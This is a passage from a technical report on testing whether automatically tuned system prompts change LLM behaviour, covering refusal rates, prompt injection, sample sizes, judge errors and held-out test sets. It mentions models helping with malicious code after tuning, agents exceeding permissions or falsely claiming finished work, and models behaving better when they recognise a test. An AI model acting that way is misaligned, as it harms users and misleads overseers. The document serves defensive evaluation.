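The memory result supports the prediction that tuned prompts consisting largely of lessons from earlier attempts should make at least some coding models less likely to refuse malicious programming requests, and that a general reminder to use judgement should restore only some of the lost refusals. GEPA's 195-line prompt for command-line tasks is of this type, and its lessons are much like SE-Agent's strategies. The result comes from one model on one benchmark, so it cannot be used to predict the size of the effect. The prediction is weaker for short prompts and for requests unrelated to code. Han and Kim's tests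 of tuned prompts do not contradict it, because they included no harmful requests.

The AFlow result supports the broader but less precise prediction that choosing versions by coding score can reduce refusals even if the model's weights never change. It applies best to prompts for systems that generate several answers and choose among them.

The fine-tuning and self-training studies give developers reasons to test refusals on both harmful and harmless requests, especially where the starting prompt makes the model decline some of the benchmark's own questions. They don't support a prediction of how a rewritten prompt would change refusals. Refusals fell by roughly 25 percentage points in those studies after 500 steps of changes to the weights of small models, and the experiments provide no way to convert that fall into an estimate for a prompt change.

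## What a test suite must cover to detect side effects

The experiments and incidents so far suggest several ways in which a tuned prompt can change behaviour, and each gives a developer something to test:

- The score may reward guessing, or answering questions that the model would otherwise refuse. The suite therefore needs unanswerable questions, harmful requests and harmless requests that sound harmful.
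- The optimiser may delete an instruction or write a more emphatic one above it. Every requirement in the starting prompt needs its own test, including those that the target benchmark ignores.
- A new line about format, length or role may change how the model handles unrelated requests, as Moon's request for brevity did.
- Lessons from past tasks may make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests in the same field. The suite for a coding assistant should include requests for malicious code.
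- A more competent agent opens more documents and uses more tools, so it has more chances to obey planted text or exceed its permissions.

Chance can shift other behaviours too, so the suite should also include some that have no suspected link to the score.

The table lists nine groups of behaviour. Most of the tests have appeared in earlier sections. XSTest is an older set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon, with 200 harmful counterparts. BBQ has multiple-choice questions about social groups, and GMMLU and INCLUDE have exam questions in many languages. Anthropic used BBQ, GMMLU and INCLUDE in 2026 to test Claude Opus 5.

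| Behaviour | Change to look for | Current test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and over-refusal | More help with harmful requests, or more refusals of harmless ones | *AIR-BENCH Live* for harmful requests, XSTest for harmless ones | A single LLM judge marks the first, and the second is small and repetitive |
| Abstention and calibration | More guesses when the answer is missing, or confidence that matches accuracy less well | The deployer's own questions with the answer removed, and factual questions with a penalty for errors | The result depends on the size of the penalty |
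| Sycophancy | The model gives up a correct position when the user presses | FIGS | Its users all disclose something personal, so it misses flattery about a user's work |
| Bias | Different answers for people who differ only in, say, gender | BBQ, plus matched pairs of the deployer's own requests | Multiple-choice answers hide differences in tone and detail |
| Privacy | The model reveals personal data from its context, or helps to trace people | The privacy categories of *AIR-BENCH Live*, plus invented customer records | The published part covers requests for help, not leaks |
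| Prompt injection | The model obeys planted instructions more often once it has read them | INFUSE, adapted to the deployer's tools | Fixed attacks understate what an attacker who adapts can do |
| Authorised actions | The agent uses more access than the task needs | FORTIS | Its tools and permissions differ from the deployer's |
| Honesty about its own work | The agent claims to have finished or checked something when it has not | ImpossibleBench tasks, with a check of the agent's final report, and MASK | The first covers only programming, and the second covers lies about facts |
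| Other tasks and languages | Lower accuracy, or replies in the wrong language | GMMLU, INCLUDE and the deployer's older tasks | Exam questions do not test long answers |

Published tests are only a starting point, because their inputs differ from those a particular service receives. The electricity supplier's suite would need cases for each behaviour that its twenty questions left unscored. A developer can find such cases by going through the starting prompt sentence by sentence and reviewing the data the assistant can access.

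The suite should also record what kind of response the model gave, not only whether it refused. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* sorts responses into six kinds, including clarifying questions and limited, safe help. Many tests count a clarifying question as a refusal. On those tests, a tuned prompt that replaced clarifying questions with flat refusals would not change the refusal rate, although users would notice the difference.

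### Why published safety results may not apply

A deployer, meaning a company that builds a service on someone else's model, still needs most of these tests even if the model's developer has published safety results, because those results describe the model under the prompts that the developer used. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026) shows how much this can matter by reporting on two set-ups. These are the model with no system prompt on the API, the interface for other companies' software, and the consumer product claude.ai with a near-final version of its system prompt.

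| Test | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got no harmful help | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Single harmful requests about child safety that got no harmful help | 100% | 100% |
| Longer conversations about child safety handled appropriately | 86% | 99% |

The model helped with 1.46% of harmful requests on claude.ai and 3.66% on the API. Over-refusal was about five times as high on claude.ai, though still below 0.5%. Anthropic's claude.ai prompt may not account for all of these differences, because claude.ai always runs the model with extended reasoning, while the API figures combine results with and without it. Neither set of figures covers a deployer's own prompt, tuned or untuned. Anthropic urges API developers to add safeguards comparable to its own prompt if their users may include minors or bad actors.

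Some problems with a model's behaviour are fixed only in the product's system prompt. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported that the models had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed this. A deployer who writes a new prompt does not get that fix, and optimisation does not select for an equivalent one unless the benchmark includes such conversations.

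A system prompt can also make a model easier to attack. In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) ran an automated attack on Llama 3.1 8B, using 100 harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 77% of them with the system message and 47% without it. The test covered one small model and one attack, but it is a reason not to assume that adding a system prompt always makes a model safer.

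*System Prompts Affect Response Bias* gives some idea of how much ordinary instructions matter. It tested 13 models under eight types of prompt, and measured readiness to refuse with a quantity called the criterion:

> c = −½ × ( z(refusal rate on harmful requests) + z(refusal rate on harmless requests) )

Here z is the conversion used for d′ earlier, and a lower c means that the model refuses more readily. The average c was 0.302 under prompts that told the model to refuse harmful requests and 0.553 under prompts that told it to answer directly where possible. If d′ stays at 2.4, which is close to the study's averages, the model would refuse 82% of harmful requests under the first type of prompt and 74% under the second. Refusals of harmless requests would fall from 6.7% to 4.0%.

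All 13 models shifted in this direction, although the three leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30 requests each. Tuning is likely to produce an instruction to answer directly, so it is worth testing for a change of several points in the refusal rate.

### The design

The basic test runs one model on the same inputs under the starting prompt and the tuned prompt, then compares the two responses to each input. Everything else should match the service users will get, including the tools, the reasoning setting and the limit on response length. Han and Kim's result for citations reversed when they raised that limit. The test should also run through the complete program, since other software may add text to the prompt, as happened with Grok.

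Many safety tests make the model always choose its most likely next word, which gives repeatable results. Beyer and colleagues recommend sampling responses as the real service does, because a model that looks safe under that setting may still produce harmful text in a significant fraction of ordinary samples. It also helps to alternate between the prompts being compared within the same period, in case the provider updates the model or its filters.

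Two more comparisons help explain a difference between the starting and tuned prompts, and a third shows how much that difference varies between optimiser runs.

| Comparison | What a difference indicates |
|---|---|
| Starting prompt and tuned prompt | A side effect, if it exceeds random variation |
| Starting prompt, run twice | Random variation in the responses |
| Starting prompt and a control prompt of equal length | An effect of length alone |
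| Tuned prompts from several optimiser runs | How much the side effect depends on chance in the search |

The control prompt is the starting prompt plus enough neutral text to match the length of the tuned one. If refusals fall by the same amount with both prompts, length is the likely cause, and shortening the tuned prompt might fix the problem. Two or three different fillers are safer than one because no text is certain to be neutral, as the remarks about honey and dolphins showed. A developer who only needs to decide whether to release a prompt can leave out the control, because users experience the whole change whatever its cause.

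Someone who plans to deploy one tuned prompt needs to test that prompt, and results from other optimiser runs can't replace that test. Testing prompts from several runs is necessary to support a broader claim about an optimiser, or when a company retunes its prompts every week.

The scorer should not be the judge that guided the optimiser. A prompt tuned to please one LLM judge may score well with the same judge in a safety test even if the behaviour is unsafe. Where possible, the scorer should check actions instead of text. For an agent that handles email, it should check whether the agent sent a customer's details to an attacker, not how the agent described its actions afterwards.

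A test suite needs longer conversations as well as single questions. On child safety, both of Anthropic's set-ups scored perfectly on single questions but differed by 13 points in longer conversations, where another model played a user who gradually steered the conversation towards harm.

If a simulated user's second message depends on the model's first reply, the original and optimised prompts soon lead to different conversations. The developer can write the user's messages in advance, which keeps the inputs identical, but some messages will fit the model's replies badly. Fixing only the user's goals and tactics is more realistic but adds random variation. It is reasonable to include some tests of each kind.

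Safety tests can also change the behaviour they measure. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. A developer who sends a thousand harmful requests from one account might be flagged and then measure a stricter model than ordinary users get. Alternating between the prompts being compared would at least keep this from favouring one of them.

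The developer should split the test cases into a working set and a final set before tuning begins. The developer can use the working set to guide repairs to the prompt, but should use the final set only to test the version chosen for release.

### How many cases are enough

Public sets of harmful requests commonly contain 100 to 500 items, according to Beyer and colleagues. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. Many side effects would be too small to detect with an interval that wide.

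Suppose that a tuned prompt lowers refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 92%. If the developer draws separate requests for each prompt, the number needed per prompt is:

> n ≈ ( 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) )² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.95, p₂ is 0.92 and p is their average. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, which means accepting a false alarm in 5% of cases where nothing has changed. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. The result is about 1,060 requests per prompt.

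Testing both prompts on the same requests usually takes far fewer requests than testing each on a separate sample. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, so separate samples will differ in difficulty by chance. Using the same requests removes that difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this kind of pairing in general because it improves precision without requiring more data.

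The developer then counts only the requests on which the outcome changed. McNemar's exact test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) used to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, works like a series of coin tosses. If the two prompts are equally safe, a change is as likely to be for the better as for the worse. With w as the share of requests that change for the worse and b as the share that change for the better, the number of shared requests needed is:

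> n ≈ ( 1.96 × √(w + b) + 0.84 × √(w + b − (w − b)²) )² / (w − b)²

If an optimised prompt loses the original prompt's correct refusals on 4% of requests and adds correct refusals on another 1%, refusals fall from 95% to 92%. Testing both prompts on the same 430 or so requests is enough to detect that drop. In a typical result, 17 requests would get worse and 4 better. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.7% of the time.

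The saving depends on how many outcomes change in each direction. If 6.5% get worse and 3.5% get better, the net fall is still three points, but detecting it takes about 870 requests. A first run on about a hundred requests gives a rough estimate of these shares. Both formulas are approximations, and the exact test needs slightly more requests.

Repeated responses do not replace new requests, because responses to the same request tend to agree. Five responses to each of 100 requests give 500 results, but if the quantity being measured has a correlation of 0.8 between repeats, those results carry as much information as about 119 independent ones (500 divided by 1 + 4 × 0.8). The same applies to requests that rephrase one another. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, notes that standard errors that allow for such clusters can be more than three times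 as large as those that assume independent results.

When there are no failures, a simpler calculation gives the highest plausible failure rate. If the true rate is u, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − u)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of u that makes this chance 5%. This bound is about 45% for five trials, 5% for 60 and 1% for 300.

The number of optimiser runs matters as well as the number of requests. If a developer tunes five prompts and none reduces safety, the optimiser might still reduce safety in as many as 45% of runs, however many requests each prompt was tested on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution, added six days after publication, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

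### Showing that a prompt is no worse

A small test would miss most changes, so a non-significant result does not show that nothing changed. A non-inferiority test is more useful. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest deterioration that would be acceptable. The tuned prompt passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the deterioration lies below that margin.

For example, suppose a developer tests 500 shared requests, and 12 change for the worse and 10 for the better. Refusals fall by a net 0.4 points, and McNemar's test shows no significant change. The standard error of the fall is 0.94 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 1.4 points to a fall of 2.2 points. The prompt therefore passes if the margin is three points and fails if it is two, although the result of the significance test is the same in both cases.

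If tuning has no real effect and 5% of outcomes change by chance, an 80% chance of passing requires about 3,900 shared requests with a one-point margin, 980 with two points and 440 with three.

The margin has to reflect how severe the harm is and how many requests the service receives, and the developer should set it before seeing any results. If a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a month, a margin of two percentage points allows up to 200 more harmful responses a month. That might be tolerable for rude jokes but not for help with weapons.

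### Testing many behaviours at once

With nine behaviours and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37% if the tests are independent. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides the 5% by nine, which raises the number of shared requests needed in the earlier example from about 430 to 720. Holm's method is less conservative. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by nine, the next smallest with 5% divided by eight, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

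Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms but makes real changes easier to miss. This is often the wrong trade-off for a safety test, because a missed change reaches users, while a false alarm only leads to a second round of testing. Developers can reasonably treat any warning in the uncorrected results as a reason to collect new cases, and use the corrected results for public claims that tuning caused a particular change.

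Non-inferiority tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if a prompt is released only when it passes on all nine behaviours, because a prompt that exceeds the margin on any behaviour still has to pass the test for that behaviour. However, harmless prompts often fail, as they do with Han and Kim's filter. With an 80% chance of passing each test, a prompt with no side effects would pass all nine only 13% of the time. Raising that to 80% with a two-point margin takes about 1,930 shared requests per behaviour instead of 980.

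Comparing several prompts adds tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a single statistical model that estimates each system's effect while treating the questions as a random sample. The model was designed to compare language models, but a developer could use it to compare a starting prompt, a control and several tuned prompts.

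Testing nine behaviours with 430 cases each, under a starting prompt, a control and five tuned prompts, requires about 27,000 responses, many of which would be whole conversations or agent runs. A small company will probably have to prioritise. It could test the two or three behaviours that matter most with the full number of cases, and use smaller sets to look only for large changes in the rest. Beyer and colleagues accept that small sets are useful for this, since they can reveal a large effect at low cost.

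### Errors in the scoring

Adding test cases does not help if the judge scores them incorrectly. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had one model judge the same responses using 12 sets of instructions that shared a definition of harm but were worded differently. The measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but varied by only 2.1 percentage points for GPT-4.1. The experiment had no human labels, so it does not show which wording was most accurate.

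Scoring both prompts with the same judge and the same wording removes part of this problem only if the judge makes the same errors for both prompts. Tuning often changes the style of the responses, and Zhang cites earlier work in which small changes in style raised the share of harmful responses that judges missed by up to 24 percentage points.

An invented example shows how a judge's errors can hide a side effect. Under the starting prompt, 5% of responses are harmful. The judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the others, so the measured rate is 6.4%. The tuned prompt makes replies terse, and 8% are now harmful, but the judge catches only 60% of them, so the measured rate is 6.6%. The measured rise is 0.2 points when the true rise is 3, and testing more requests would not correct the error.

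Beyer and colleagues found a published comparison whose conclusion changed when human reviewers replaced the automated judge. The judge rated OpenAI's o1 as safer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. They estimated from the published chart that o1 resisted 274 (88%) and Sonnet 247 (79%), a difference that would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. The judge had underestimated both models, Sonnet by more than o1. Human reviewers put the figures at 92% for o1 and 90% for Sonnet, a difference well within chance.

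On a separate set of 250 harmless requests, o1 answered about 232 correctly and Sonnet about 222, a difference Beyer and colleagues call inconclusive (p = 0.12). They used a test for separate samples, although both models received the same requests. If o1 succeeded on 12 requests where Sonnet failed, and failed on 2 where Sonnet succeeded, a paired test would give p = 0.013. The actual split cannot be worked out from the published totals, so the difference might be real.

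They suggest that people check about 100 responses whenever a new method might change the output. For a tuned prompt, that means checking 100 under each prompt to see whether the judge's errors differ. This check has a margin of error of several percentage points, so it will reveal only large differences. A paired test also makes a more targeted check practical. If 5% of 430 outcomes change, a person can read all of the 20 or so pairs that decide the result. The random check of 100 responses per prompt is still needed, because the targeted check would not catch cases where the judge missed harm under the tuned prompt and so recorded no change.

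### The list can never be complete

Any fixed list of behaviours leaves some out. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its standard tests did not cover sycophancy, and the next omission may be a behaviour that nobody has named yet. Three measures do not depend on a list, but each has gaps.

One way to detect side effects is to run several hundred ordinary past inputs under both prompts and have a reader describe any differences in the outputs, without knowing which prompt produced which. The reader might notice, for instance, that one set of replies never mentions the help desk. This works well for common changes, but if a side effect appears in one input in a thousand, a sample of 500 has only a 39% chance of including at least one case. Past inputs also cannot represent attacks that have not yet happened.

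Reading the prompt's edits takes little time and can reveal a deleted rule before any testing. A reviewer should read all the edits, not mainly those about safety. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked system prompts, found that the prompts consist mainly of operational instructions, with much less language about values or refusal. Most edits to such prompts will therefore concern things like tools and formats.

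Edits to role and format may matter more than they seem to. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) found that, across 17 models, instructions about role and format changed internal processing deeply, while safety instructions barely changed it. The depth of the change correlated strongly with the size of the effect on behaviour (0.76). The study compared types of instruction, not edits made by an optimiser, but it supports checking changes to role and format as carefully as changes to a safety rule. A reviewer who reads the edits will still miss text whose effect nobody could guess, and interactions between two harmless sentences are even harder to foresee.

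Monitoring after release covers real users and inputs that no tester imagined. A developer can give the tuned prompt to a small share of users, keep the starting prompt for the rest, and compare refusals, complaints and tool use. Monitoring also helps if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a possibility that OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra discusses. But some users suffer harm before anyone detects it, and many never report it. A customer who receives a false cancellation date has no reason to complain until the bill arrives. Rare but severe failures may not occur during a short trial.

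### When a test becomes a target

The other objection is that once a developer uses a listed safety test to choose between prompts, the chosen prompt may owe its result to luck or to a fault in the test. This is most obvious when the optimiser's objective includes the safety score, but a simple pass mark can cause the same problem because it also selects prompts.

Suppose an optimiser produces ten prompts, each of which lowers refusals from 95% to 92%, and the developer releases the first that passes a test with 80% power to detect that drop. Each prompt has a 20% chance of passing, so if the results are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one will pass. Testing every prompt on the same requests makes the results less independent and lowers that figure, but repeated attempts still make the test much less likely to prevent a release than its stated power suggests.

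Tests kept in reserve are the main defence. Someone outside the tuning work should hold them, run them once on the version intended for release and report only whether it passed. If it fails, the developer can return to the working set, but the next version needs new reserved cases, because reusing the old ones would gradually turn them into another working set. Beyer and colleagues propose that the makers of public safety benchmarks regularly release new held-out sets, for example every quarter, which would spare small companies some of this work.

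A deployer could keep every failure it has found and rerun them all after each tuning, much as OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. This would show whether an old problem has returned. The collection cannot serve as a held-out test set, however, because the deployer has already seen the cases and may have written instructions to handle them.

A reserve can detect side effects only in the behaviours it tests. If the same person writes the working and reserved cases, both sets will probably omit the same things, so someone who has not seen the working set should write part of the reserve. The reserve must also be as large as the calculations above require. Thirty reserved requests without a failure would still be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 10%.
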